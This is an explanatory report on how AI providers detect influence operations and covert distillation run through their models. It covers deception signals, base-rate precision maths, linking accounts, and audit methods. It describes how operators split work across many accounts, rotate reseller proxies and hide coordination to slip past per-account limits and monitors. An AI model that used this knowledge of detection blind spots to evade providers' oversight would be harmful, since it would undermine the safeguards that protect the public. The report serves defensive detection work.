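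Such a letter is deceptive because the person named on it never agreed to send it. If a resident reads a draft, agrees with it and sends it, the letter is the resident's, whether a neighbour, a lobbyist or a language model wrote it. The unnamed sponsor is a separate and lesser problem. Hiding a sponsor's identity to manipulate opinion would meet OpenAI's definition of an influence operation, but so would a good deal of ordinary lobbying. Custom wording also slightly exaggerates how much thought residents gave the issue, because an official may take twenty different letters as a sign that twenty people each thought carefully about water heaters.

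A British service called Objector falls on the acceptable side of that line. Officials may dread the service, but its users are real people who have chosen to object. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis prepared for California legislators, Objector scans planning applications, ranks possible grounds for objection and writes letters and speeches for residents. The provider of the model behind such a service would see one API customer producing objections in bulk, many of them in the first person.

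California has now written part of this distinction into law. *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026), which the governor approved on September 30, bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. Several state laws on public records and meetings now also exclude AI systems from the "persons" who can take part, but let people use AI for their own participation if the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with what an ordinary person would do. This limits volume only per person, so twenty thousand residents who send one letter each are within the limit.

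The ban covers only impersonation that involves AI, so if CiviClick used none, the ban would not have applied to its emails even if every name on them was false. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. Such a system could discard a letter from a disabled resident who needed AI's help to write it, and let through a forged letter that a person typed.

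Oakland Privacy, one of two civil liberties groups that opposed the California bill, argued that bulk emails from advocates can be legitimate, and that officials could not identify the legitimate ones without intruding on people's privacy. Model providers have the same difficulty, because they can see who asked for 85 letters but not whether 85 people agreed to sign them.

### Campaign texts and invented influencers

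The same rule applies to election campaigns, which send large numbers of text messages. Suppose a candidate's staff ask a model for forty versions of a reminder to vote, one for each neighbourhood, and volunteers send them under their own names and the candidate's. Nobody is misled about who sent them. If the messages were instead signed by an invented neighbour, the campaign would be deceiving voters, even if the texts were otherwise identical.

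Firms that run AI influencers invent a character, write its posts and rent it to advertisers. An openly virtual character can model a brand's shoes without deceiving anyone, but a post in which she says a cream cleared up her eczema is a lie, because she never had eczema. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California law already forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election.

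Selling face cream this way is fraud or spam, not an influence operation, because it doesn't aim to sway opinion or politics. A provider can act against it without deciding which label fits. But the same characters could start praising a politician the next day, and some marketing firms, such as the one behind the pro-Marcos comments, have taken political work.

### Features that separate the groups better than bulk

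Who the messages appear to come from matters more than how many versions there are, and this is often clear from the requests. Five features are more informative than the number of versions, although each also appears in innocent accounts.

**Many invented speakers.** The property company invented a nurse, a student and a baker. In Trolling Stone, the invented speakers were news outlets. OpenAI found six Facebook pages posing as Argentinian media, all registered on October 14 and 15, 2025, with administrators in countries including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. Novelists also invent speakers, and advertisers can appear to, because in marketing a "persona" is usually a type of customer. Swipe Insight's *Meta launches Advantage+ feature to tailor ad copy variations to personas* (2025) describes a tool that writes different copy for each type. Searching prompts for the word "persona" would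 flag many shops, so a check has to establish whether the persona is the speaker or the audience.

**First-person claims of residence or experience.** "My rent just went up £90" is a claim about the writer's own life, unlike "Tenants get the bill". Data Center Bandwagon's operators made false claims of this kind when they posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States. The secretary of a tenants' association could honestly produce the same pattern by helping thirty members write up their own complaints about one landlord. All thirty complaints would be true, written in the first person and sent from one account, but the provider would have no way to check any tenant's rent.

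**Requests to hide origin or AI authorship.** The operators behind the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove clues that they were Russian. One such clue appeared in an article on the institute's website, which called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for traffic light in Russian and several related languages. OpenAI took this as a sign of machine translation. No Bell's user asked for text without em dashes and in the style of a human journalist. Many copywriters and students ask for the same, as do people who dislike em dashes. Requests to hide one's origin are rarer and are stronger evidence of an influence operation. Even so, a Russian engineer applying for a job in Leeds may want a cover letter with no trace of Russian grammar, though she signs it with her own name.

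**Mismatch between the prompt's language and the claimed identity.** In an operation that OpenAI named Silver Lining Playbook, users wrote emails to American officials and analysts on behalf of a consulting firm supposedly based in Hong Kong. This looked like an attempt to recruit the recipients, not to sway the public. The users prompted in Simplified Chinese, which is usual in mainland China, while Hong Kong normally uses Traditional characters. But a real Hong Kong firm could easily employ someone from Shanghai, and a real Israeli institute could employ many Russian speakers. A baker in Alder Bay who asks in Polish for an English comment about her own rent shows the same mismatch. Used alone, this feature would mostly pick out immigrants, so providers should always combine it with other evidence.

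**Tools for running many accounts.** Data Center Bandwagon's operators asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. An agency that manages Facebook pages for forty restaurants needs much the same code, but it has no reason to hide from Facebook that one company runs them all. The operators uploaded a work report that recommended using backup accounts and separating the activity of different accounts so that the platform would not detect coordination. Trying to evade detection is much stronger evidence of an influence operation than automation is, though a researcher testing platforms' defences might ask for help with both.

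The next table applies the features to several accounts. The novelist, the bicycle shop and the property company are invented, and the service is modelled on Objector.

| Account | Invented speakers | First-person claims | Hiding origin or coordination | Language mismatch | Tools for many accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle shop | No | No | No | No | No |
| Service that drafts planning objections | No | Yes, from real residents | No | Sometimes | No |
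| Novelist | Yes | Yes, in fiction | No | No | No |
| Property company | Yes | Yes, false | No | No | No |
| Burke Institute | Probably | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Yes | Yes, false | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bicycle shop had the most paraphrases of the Alder Bay examples but none of the five features. Data Center Bandwagon had all five, so a reviewer could be fairly confident about it without knowing how many comments it requested.

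The prompt for ten angry residents is the same whether it comes from the novelist or the property company, but the rest of the conversation may show where the text will go. The company's employee might paste in the newspaper's story about the tram and ask for comments that fit under it, as the Fish Food user did with an article from REST Media. A novelist is more likely to mention a chapter. If the conversation contains neither clue, the reviewer has only a suspicion based on the ten comments and should record it as such in the file.

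### Operators run tests too

A user may say that a batch of variants is for an A/B test, and this can be true even in an influence operation. In their work report, Data Center Bandwagon's operators recommended combining ordinary posts with paid Facebook ads, supported by what OpenAI summarises as "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". They also advised building up accounts with posts about daily life and current affairs before using them to push a message. Apart from the false identities and the precautions against detection, most of this advice would pass as a marketing plan.

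OpenAI's account of the Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi contains a cruder example of revision. In late October 2025, accounts began posting memes that accused her of far-right connections, under a hashtag that meant "right-wing symbiont" in slightly unnatural Japanese. By November, accounts were posting the same memes with a more idiomatic version, and one YouTube channel had used both hashtags on versions of the same video. OpenAI concluded that the same operators had probably updated the hashtag. The channel's most popular video had four views, so the operators are unlikely to have learned from their audience that the wording needed fixing.

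Testing therefore shows that someone cares about results, which is true of both bicycle shops and propaganda offices. A reviewer who is told that the messages are ad tests can ask for the advertiser's name and the page the ad will link to. A shop can answer both questions quickly. An influence operator can also answer them, using a front company and a website, but the reviewer can then look the company up.

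## How many alerts would be wrong

Looking up a company takes a reviewer a few minutes, which is manageable for a few hundred customers but impractical for a million. A provider therefore needs to know how many accounts a check will flag and how many of those will be legitimate. Four rates matter here. The base rate is the share of all accounts that belong to influence operations. The detection rate is the share of those accounts that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to influence operations.

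A check with a high detection rate can still have very low precision, because precision also depends on the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the connection. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, then:

precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The fraction is the share of all accounts that the check flags correctly, divided by the share that it flags, correctly or not.

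Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains the rule with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

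### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a provider has 100 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to influence operations. A broad check flags accounts that obtain many messages making the same point. A narrow check flags them only if they also show signs of deception, such as invented speakers combined with attempts to hide the user's location.

| | Broad check | Narrow check |
|---|---|---|
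| Detection rate | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.001% |
| Operators' accounts flagged | 800 | 500 |
| Operators' accounts missed | 200 | 500 |
| Legitimate accounts flagged | 999,990 | About 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.08% | 33% |

The broad check classifies 99% of accounts correctly, but flagging nobody would classify 99.999% correctly. Even if the check caught all 1,000 operators' accounts, its precision would rise only from 0.08% to 0.1%.

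Axelsson found the same pattern in software that detects network break-ins. In his example, two intrusions a day leave traces in 20 of a million log records. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real if the software detects every intrusion, and 58% if it detects only 70% of them. The share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate.

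The narrow check misses 300 more operators' accounts than the broad one and spares about 999,000 legitimate customers. This result assumes that signs of deception appear in 500 of the 800 operators' accounts that the broad check flags, but in only one in 1,000 of the legitimate accounts it flags. The second figure is the hardest assumption to meet. Shops that want headlines should be easy to exclude, but novelists and teachers who ask for text in the voices of ten angry residents will be harder. If one in 100 of the legitimate accounts showed the signs, the narrow check would flag 10,000 legitimate accounts, and its precision would fall below 5%.

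### Combining signals

A signal's likelihood ratio is its detection rate divided by its false positive rate, or how many times more common the signal is among operators' accounts than among legitimate ones. The ratio makes it easier to see what each signal contributes, because multiplying the odds that an account is an operator's before seeing the signal by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

In the example, the odds that a random account belongs to an influence operation are 1 to 99,999. The broad check flags 80% of operation accounts and 1% of other accounts, so a flag multiplies the odds by 80, to about 1 to 1,250. Among flagged accounts, signs of deception appear in 62.5% of operation accounts and 0.1% of others, so finding them multiplies the odds by 625, to about 1 to 2, or one chance in three.

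Multiplying the ratios works only if each new ratio is measured among accounts that already show the earlier signals. Suppose 40% of operators' accounts and 2% of legitimate accounts obtain an unusually large number of finished messages, a ratio of 20. Someone who multiplied 80 by 20 would conclude that an account with both high volume and high paraphrase multiplicity has a 1.6% chance of belonging to an operation.

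But anyone who collects forty versions of a message also collects at least forty messages, so the two signs are not independent. If half of the flagged legitimate accounts and half of the flagged operators' accounts have a high volume, then volume has a ratio of 1 among flagged accounts. The chance stays at 0.08%, and the multiplication overstates it twentyfold.

Signs of deception also tend to occur together in legitimate accounts. A novelist who invents speakers will write first-person claims for them. The baker who asks in Polish for an English comment is more likely than other customers to want the Polish phrasing removed, so a score that treats the language mismatch and the request to remove that phrasing as independent evidence counts her background twice. A provider can avoid this by counting how many accounts in its logs show the whole combination, though it will know of few operators'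 accounts to compare them with.

Combining signals helps most when they come from different kinds of evidence. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2026) combined the timing of social media posts with a language model's assessment of each account. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing averaged 0.23, timing alone scored 0.65, the language model alone scored 0.29, and the two together scored 0.72. Although the language model was a poor detector by itself, it added information that timing did not provide.

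### Which figures exist

User numbers are the easiest input to find. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 item that cites Bloomberg. The example therefore has about as many accounts as ChatGPT has paying users. If there were 1.2 billion accounts and operators still held 1,000 of them, the narrow check would flag 12,000 legitimate users and have a precision of 4%.

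The number of operators' accounts is a guess, because OpenAI seldom reports how many accounts it banned. If the 30 operations it has exposed averaged 20 accounts each, that would make 600 accounts over two and a half years, plus an unknown number from undetected operations.

No provider appears to have published the detection rate or false positive rate of a check for paraphrased messages. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes the company's methods and appeals process but gives no error rates. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) comes closer, reporting that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026.

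If those reversals were the only mistakes, 0.4% of the bans were wrong. If bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, the figure would be 11%, or 1.2 million accounts. The true rate is probably between the two, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. In the previous half-year, Anthropic reversed only about 3% of appealed bans. The totals cover bans for every reason, so they don't measure how well Anthropic's checks for influence operations perform.

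Academic detectors give some idea of the false positive rate, though they work from public posts. On a set of accounts that included a Chinese operation, the detector that Liu, Halder and colleagues built caught 47% of the operation's accounts, and 84% of its alerts were correct. This implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.17% of legitimate accounts. Operators made up almost 2% of that set, and a smaller share of alerts would be correct if operators were rarer. Among 100 million accounts with 1,000 operators, the same rates would produce about 470 correct alerts and 170,000 wrong ones, so only about 0.3% of alerts would be correct.

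The 0.17% is a rough estimate, based on about five wrong flags among some 2,800 legitimate accounts. It may also be too high for accounts in general, because those legitimate accounts had been discussing the same topics as the operators. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures how much the choice of innocent cases affects test results for software that spots AI agents under an attacker's control. When 2% of the cases were attacks, one detector had a precision of 12% if all the innocent cases were ordinary and 4% if they were all difficult. A paraphrase check will similarly look much better when tested on homework questions than on advertising agencies' requests.

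Small tests can also make a detector look more precise than it is. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial filter for harmful text, calculates precision from the pessimistic ends of its confidence intervals, because a filter that made no false flags in the test would otherwise appear to have a precision of 100%. To show with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.001%, a tester needs to run the detector on about 300,000 legitimate accounts without one wrong flag.

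A provider can estimate the false positive rate without reading any conversations by running the check on all its accounts, counting the flags, and not acting on them. Operators' accounts are so rare that the share of accounts flagged is almost exactly the false positive rate. If the check flags 0.9% of accounts, roughly 0.9% of legitimate customers would be affected.

### Changing the assumptions

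The base rate is harder to estimate, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible base rates. The table below does this for the two checks and for a version of the narrow check that wrongly flags ten times as many accounts.

| Operators' accounts per 100 million | Broad check (80%, 1%) | Narrow check (50%, 0.001%) | Narrow check with more errors (50%, 0.01%) |
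|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.008% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 33% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 83% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 7% | 98% | 83% |

The broad check has low precision in every row. Half of its alerts would be right only if about 1.2 million of the 100 million accounts belonged to influence operations. A provider therefore does not need to know the base rate to rule out acting on bulk and paraphrases alone. But the narrow check's precision ranges from 0.5% to 98%, so a provider should not rely on the one-in-three figure until it has measured its own false positive rate.

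A provider can raise the base rate by checking fewer accounts. If 5% of customers ask for text about politics or public disputes, and all the operators are among them, the broad check would wrongly flag about 50,000 accounts instead of a million, and its precision would rise to 1.6%. The check would no longer cover the bicycle shop, but it would still cover the tenants' groups and election campaigns, whose requests look most like an operator's. The true false positive rate in this group would probably be above 1%, and everyone wrongly flagged would be taking part in politics.

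### What a given precision justifies

The first limit is how many accounts reviewers can check. At 20 minutes per account, one person would need about three months to review the narrow check's 1,500 alerts and about 185 years to review the broad check's million. With a fixed number of reviewers, a provider does better to rank accounts and review the highest-ranked first than to choose a threshold in advance.

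Standard test scores can hide this difference. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), language models looked for employees who were stealing from or sabotaging a simulated company. Two models tied at 0.80 on a common measure of accuracy, but one reported three people and the other reported 41.

The broad check can still be useful as a filter that decides which conversations a language model reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to block attempts to get around a model's safety rules, running a classifier that needs more computation only on content flagged by one that needs less. In the example, the language model would read the conversations of a million accounts, and people would see only those that showed signs of deception.

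Suppose a wrong ban does 19 times as much harm as leaving an operator's account open for a while longer. A ban is then justified only if the chance that the account belongs to an operation is above 19 / (19 + 1), or 95%. A needless review does much less harm. If finding an operator's account is worth 100 reviews, reviewing is worthwhile at any precision above 1%. By these figures, the narrow check's 33% precision justifies a review but not a ban, and the broad check's 0.08% justifies neither. A provider may prefer other figures, but a ban will still need much stronger evidence than a review.

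Anthropic made this kind of trade-off when it released its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most of the people affected would be legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could have been catastrophic and that blocked users still got an answer from a less capable model. An update in August 2026 cut these blocks by about 85%. As of September 2026, Anthropic also charges for requests it blocks before the model answers, but only in the categories with its lowest false positive rates.

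A missed batch of comments usually does far less harm than a missed request for help with a weapon, so a provider has less reason to accept false positives when looking for influence operations. It can still reasonably ask a customer what some messages are for on evidence that would be far too weak for a ban.

Another way to reduce errors is to wait before responding to an alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses rules for doing this, because responding to every alarm is costly when intruders are rare. Waiting a few weeks would remove a garden centre that writes its catalogue once a year from the list, but not an agency that writes advertisements every Monday. A reviewer would learn nothing more from the agency's fourth alert than from its first.

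Reviewers may also stop trusting alerts if too many are false. Axelsson cites research on power stations and paper mills suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If the same is true of account reviewers, a precision of one in three is too low. But reviewers may tolerate more false alarms, because they open files all day and expect most to be harmless, whereas an alarm interrupts a plant operator's other work. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security.

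### Estimating what the check misses

Wrong alerts are easier to count than missed operations, because nobody reviews the accounts that the check didn't flag. If 1,000 of 100 million accounts belonged to operators, reviewers auditing accounts at random would have to read an average of 100,000 files to find one.

A better audit samples more heavily where misses are likely. Continuing the example, reviewers read all 1,500 accounts that the narrow check flagged and find 500 operators' accounts. They then read a random 400 of the 20,000 accounts that scored just below the threshold and find four more. That 1% rate suggests about 200 missed accounts in that group, though with so few cases the real number could be between 80 and 500. Finally, they read 400 of the remaining accounts and find none. The audit still can't usefully estimate how many operators' accounts look ordinary, because up to 0.75%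 of the remaining accounts, or 750,000, could belong to operations.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used this method to audit software that classified instructions written for a coding assistant. Two people independently labelled 60 items from each of three groups without seeing the software's answers, and the results were weighted by group size. The software's estimated detection rate was 67%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 87%, even though the items it was looking for were far more common than influence operations.

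A language model can read more files than people can. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic had Claude rate a random sample of conversations for signs of misuse. Anthropic grouped the conversations by subject and compared the ratings with its safety classifiers' decisions. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, which suggested they were missing some misuse. They had also wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A provider could use the same comparison to learn which kinds of customer its paraphrase check wrongly flags most often.

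The method is less suited to finding rare operators. A million conversations from a million different accounts would include about ten from influence operations. If the model wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless conversations, those ten would be hidden among about 1,000 false alerts. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, and Anthropic does not ban anyone based on its groupings alone.

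Real influence operations are rare, but a provider can still estimate its detection rate by planting test accounts. Staff open accounts and behave like known operators, for example by pasting in a news story and asking for seven tweets about it, written as if by different people. If the check flags 26 of 40 such accounts, its detection rate for that kind of behaviour is about 65%, with a margin of roughly 14 points either way. Staff should also plant accounts that imitate innocent users, such as a novelist or the secretary of a tenants' group, to measure how often reviewers mistake innocent people for operators. The reviewers should not know which accounts are planted.

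Staff can only plant accounts that imitate tactics they already know about. Detectors trained on known accounts have the same weakness. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on detecting misinformation, notes that they find only accounts resembling those they were trained on, so their accuracy scores of over 80% are weak evidence of how well they would detect new operations.

Tips from outside help test this, because they don't depend on what the provider's staff thought to look for. Whenever another company or a researcher reports an operation, the provider can run its check on the old logs and record whether it would have flagged the accounts. No Bell, which OpenAI investigated after a lead from Meta, would count as a miss. The sample will be small, and it will favour operations visible on social platforms. A provider should record detection by operation as well as by account, because one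 account can expose many others, and a check that misses half of the accounts may still find more than half of the operations. OpenAI learned about the Chinese "cyber special operations" from a single ChatGPT user.

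## Finding work split across many accounts

A check that scores one account at a time can miss an operator who uses several. If an operator wants *M* messages a day and the provider allows each account *L*, the operator needs *M*/*L* accounts, rounded up. To get 400 comments a day, the operator needs eight accounts at a limit of 50, 40 at a limit of 10, and 80 at a limit of 5. With enough accounts, the operator can still get 400 comments however low the limit is.

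Operators do split work this way. Anthropic banned 29 Claude accounts that one person in Bangladesh had used in rotation to invent news favouring the Awami League, a party that lost power there in 2024. The operator's program requested the same batch each time: 15 headlines, three stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which makes about 100 batches, or three to four per account if the operator divided them evenly. A limit low enough to stop one batch would also have stopped the bicycle shop, which asked for 15 headlines too.

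### What an extra account costs

An operator who wants to get around a per-account limit has to pay for every additional account. The best public evidence on the price of accounts concerns other kinds of service. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) describes an index of what vendors charge to get a fake account past a text-message check on more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost on average $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. The analysis appeared in *Science* as *Mapping the online manipulation economy*. The university's summary gives no price for an account with a model provider, so the next table only illustrates the scale.

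| Daily limit per account | Accounts needed for 400 comments | Verification at the US price | Verification at the Japanese price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | $2.08 | $39.44 |
| 10 | 40 | $10.40 | $197.20 |
| 5 | 80 | $20.80 | $394.40 |

Cutting the limit from 50 to 5 would cost the operator less than $19 at the American price, and it would stop anyone who wanted six versions of a slogan from getting them.

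These figures leave out subscriptions, the operator's time and the replacement of banned accounts. A provider can also ask for more than a phone number. Anthropic sometimes requires proof of identity when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from a country it does not serve. An identity check probably costs an operator more than a lower limit does, though nobody seems to have published a figure. Operators also have larger expenses elsewhere. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. At that price, 400 ready-made comments would cost €20 a day.

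If an operator uses eight accounts and the provider recognises that they belong to the same operator, it can apply a single limit to all of them, so the seven extra accounts don't let the operator generate more. A limit on bulk generation therefore works only as well as the provider can link accounts.

### How providers link accounts

Researchers studying social platforms faced this problem before model providers did. Antonakaki and Ioannidis describe how the field moved from looking for individual bots to mapping networks of accounts that behave in unexpectedly similar ways, for example by sharing the same link within a short time. A model provider can map a similar network from payment details, connection data, and the timing and content of requests.

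Payment and connection data are the most direct evidence. In a case Anthropic published in February 2026, a set of accounts shared payment methods and showed identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request, to trace the accounts to particular researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

A repeated prompt template can link accounts that have no payment or connection data in common. Anthropic removed an operation whose accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. The operation was aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its members worked through a shared AI agent, whose memory files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace. At least four of the people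 involved worked for the organization's official media outlets.

Paraphrases of one message are weaker evidence when they come from several accounts, because strangers often make the same complaint. To find these paraphrases, the provider runs its grouping software on messages from many accounts together instead of on each account separately.

Evidence from outside the model can also help. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, used one Claude account to fill about 70 invented news sites. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites also shared a hosting set-up, which let investigators tie them to one operator.

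### Scoring linked accounts together

Suppose the property company in Alder Bay wants 24 comments against the tram, and its employee uses four accounts, A to D, to request six each. Each account has a multiplicity score of 6, so a threshold of 10 flags none of them.

The provider's software treats accounts as points in a graph and draws a line between two of them if the evidence that they belong together adds up to at least 4. A shared payment card counts 4, an identical long prompt template 3, variants of the same message 2 and a shared internet connection 1. (These weights are invented. A provider would set its own from accounts whose owners it already knows.)

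Two innocent people also appear in the data. The secretary of a tenants' group has asked for four comments about the tram and rents, and an accountant in the property company's building uses the same internet connection as A and B.

| Accounts | What they have in common | Total | Line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Card, connection, message | 7 | Yes |
| B and C, B and D, C and D | Template, message | 5 | Yes |
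| A and C, A and D | Message | 2 | No |
| The secretary and any of A to D | Message | 2 | No |
| The accountant and A or B | Connection | 1 | No |

The software then treats all accounts connected by lines, directly or through other accounts, as one group. A has no line to C or D, but it is in their group because all three connect to B. The software pools the group's 24 comments and calculates the score as if one account had obtained them. If two comments are near copies and one strays from the point, the score is 21, well above the threshold.

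Lowering the requirement for a line from 4 to 2 would add the secretary to the group and raise its score to 25, so linking an innocent person who writes about the same subject makes the whole group look more suspicious. Lowering the requirement to 1 would add the accountant, who would not change the score but could lose an account if the provider banned the group. A provider can avoid this by pooling messages to decide which groups to examine and then judging each account separately.

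### Innocent accounts that look linked

Colleagues in an office share a connection and often a company card, and they copy prompts from each other. VPN customers share IP addresses with thousands of strangers. An advertising agency may use one template for forty clients. A Kenyan operator whom Anthropic banned used the same instructions word for word for retail brands and for batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising the energy minister. If the operator had kept separate accounts for each kind of work, the template would have linked the accounts correctly, but pooling their messages would have mixed shop promotions with propaganda.

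Resellers cause worse errors because the people behind their accounts may be unconnected. Anthropic found that one reseller's proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed one client's traffic with other customers' requests. Some resellers also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so a linked account may belong to a victim.

Chance matches also add up quickly. A provider with 100 million accounts has about 5,000 trillion pairs of accounts. If one unrelated pair in a billion looked linked by coincidence, the software would draw 5 million false links. Starting from accounts that are already suspicious avoids most of them. If reviewers compared the 1,500 accounts flagged by the narrow check in the earlier example with every other account on the service, the same error rate would produce only about 150 false links.

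### The campaigns to copy Claude

The best-documented cases of split work are attempts to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but several Chinese AI companies did it covertly with Claude through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September Anthropic had found much larger campaigns, and Alibaba alone accounted for over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

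The table compares the traffic per account with that of the hypothetical comment operation, assuming its operator asks for ten comments at a time.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Period not given |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to about 860 |
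| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, customer requests passed to Claude over 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Hypothetical comment operation | 40 a day | 8 | 5 |

Anthropic detected the campaigns it reported in February by their volume, their repetitive prompts and their focus on a few abilities, such as coding and tool use. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. Anthropic then identified the companies responsible from connection data, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. Some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans. MiniMax also redirected nearly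 half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Alibaba's requests shared an obvious trait, a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some of the accounts there also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a link between two accounts showed that they used the same reseller but not that they had the same client. Anthropic now tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's accounts together.

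In 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory about campaigns of this kind. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly route millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. According to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*, they also use several cloud providers and third-party aggregators, which automatically scramble user metadata. A provider that receives requests through an aggregator may have little besides the text to link them.

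### Why influence operations are harder to find

On its busiest day, Alibaba sent about 75,000 times as many requests as the comment operation would. The Moonshot campaign is closer to the comment operation, because each account sent only about six requests a day. Anthropic found it anyway, presumably because 5,380 accounts on one proxy network leave many more traces in common than eight accounts would.

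*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested how well a provider could link accounts using only the text of their requests. In each week of real chat traffic, Khilar replaced 50 accounts with accounts working together to copy a model. These accounts sent about 1,640 requests that week, or roughly five per account per day. Detection software then looked for groups of accounts whose requests were unusually alike, compared with the most similar groups in earlier weeks.

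Three versions of this software caught simple campaigns, which asked only mathematics questions, in 86–100% of weeks, and raised false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of these campaigns. However, the 50 accounts made up 14–50% of all accounts in the test. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no version of the software both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms rare. In the earlier example, operators made up 0.001% of 100 million accounts, and they would not all be working together.

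Khilar's explanation is that ordinary users also behave alike. A homework deadline can lead hundreds of students to ask about the same problem, and software can spot a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week. Comments against the tram would be easier to find in a quiet week than after the town council had voted on it, when an operator would most want them. The similarity among ordinary accounts also roughly doubled between two periods of the same chat log, so a provider has to keep measuring it.

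The software also could not distinguish copying from testing. When Khilar added innocent groups running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, the software raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for the campaigns.

Text was much more useful when some of the accounts were already known. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96–100% of the full set. Real investigations would do worse, because the test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, and its thresholds were fitted to the test data. But the result supports searching outwards from one confirmed account rather than searching all traffic for groups.

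### Patterns across many conversations

A provider can also look for split work by summarising conversations to find common subjects. Clio, the Anthropic tool that Tamkin and colleagues describe, does this across users. A model briefly describes each conversation, and software converts the descriptions to embeddings and clusters them. A model then titles the clusters and groups them under broader headings, which an analyst can browse.

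In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Anthropic's Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. For most research, Anthropic protects privacy by discarding clusters that come from very few accounts, but it keeps them for safety investigations and lets a small number of authorised staff trace a cluster back to the accounts.

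One cluster that Clio found closely resembles a split comment operation. Many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that someone was coordinating the accounts and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues note that simple text matching would have missed several such cases.

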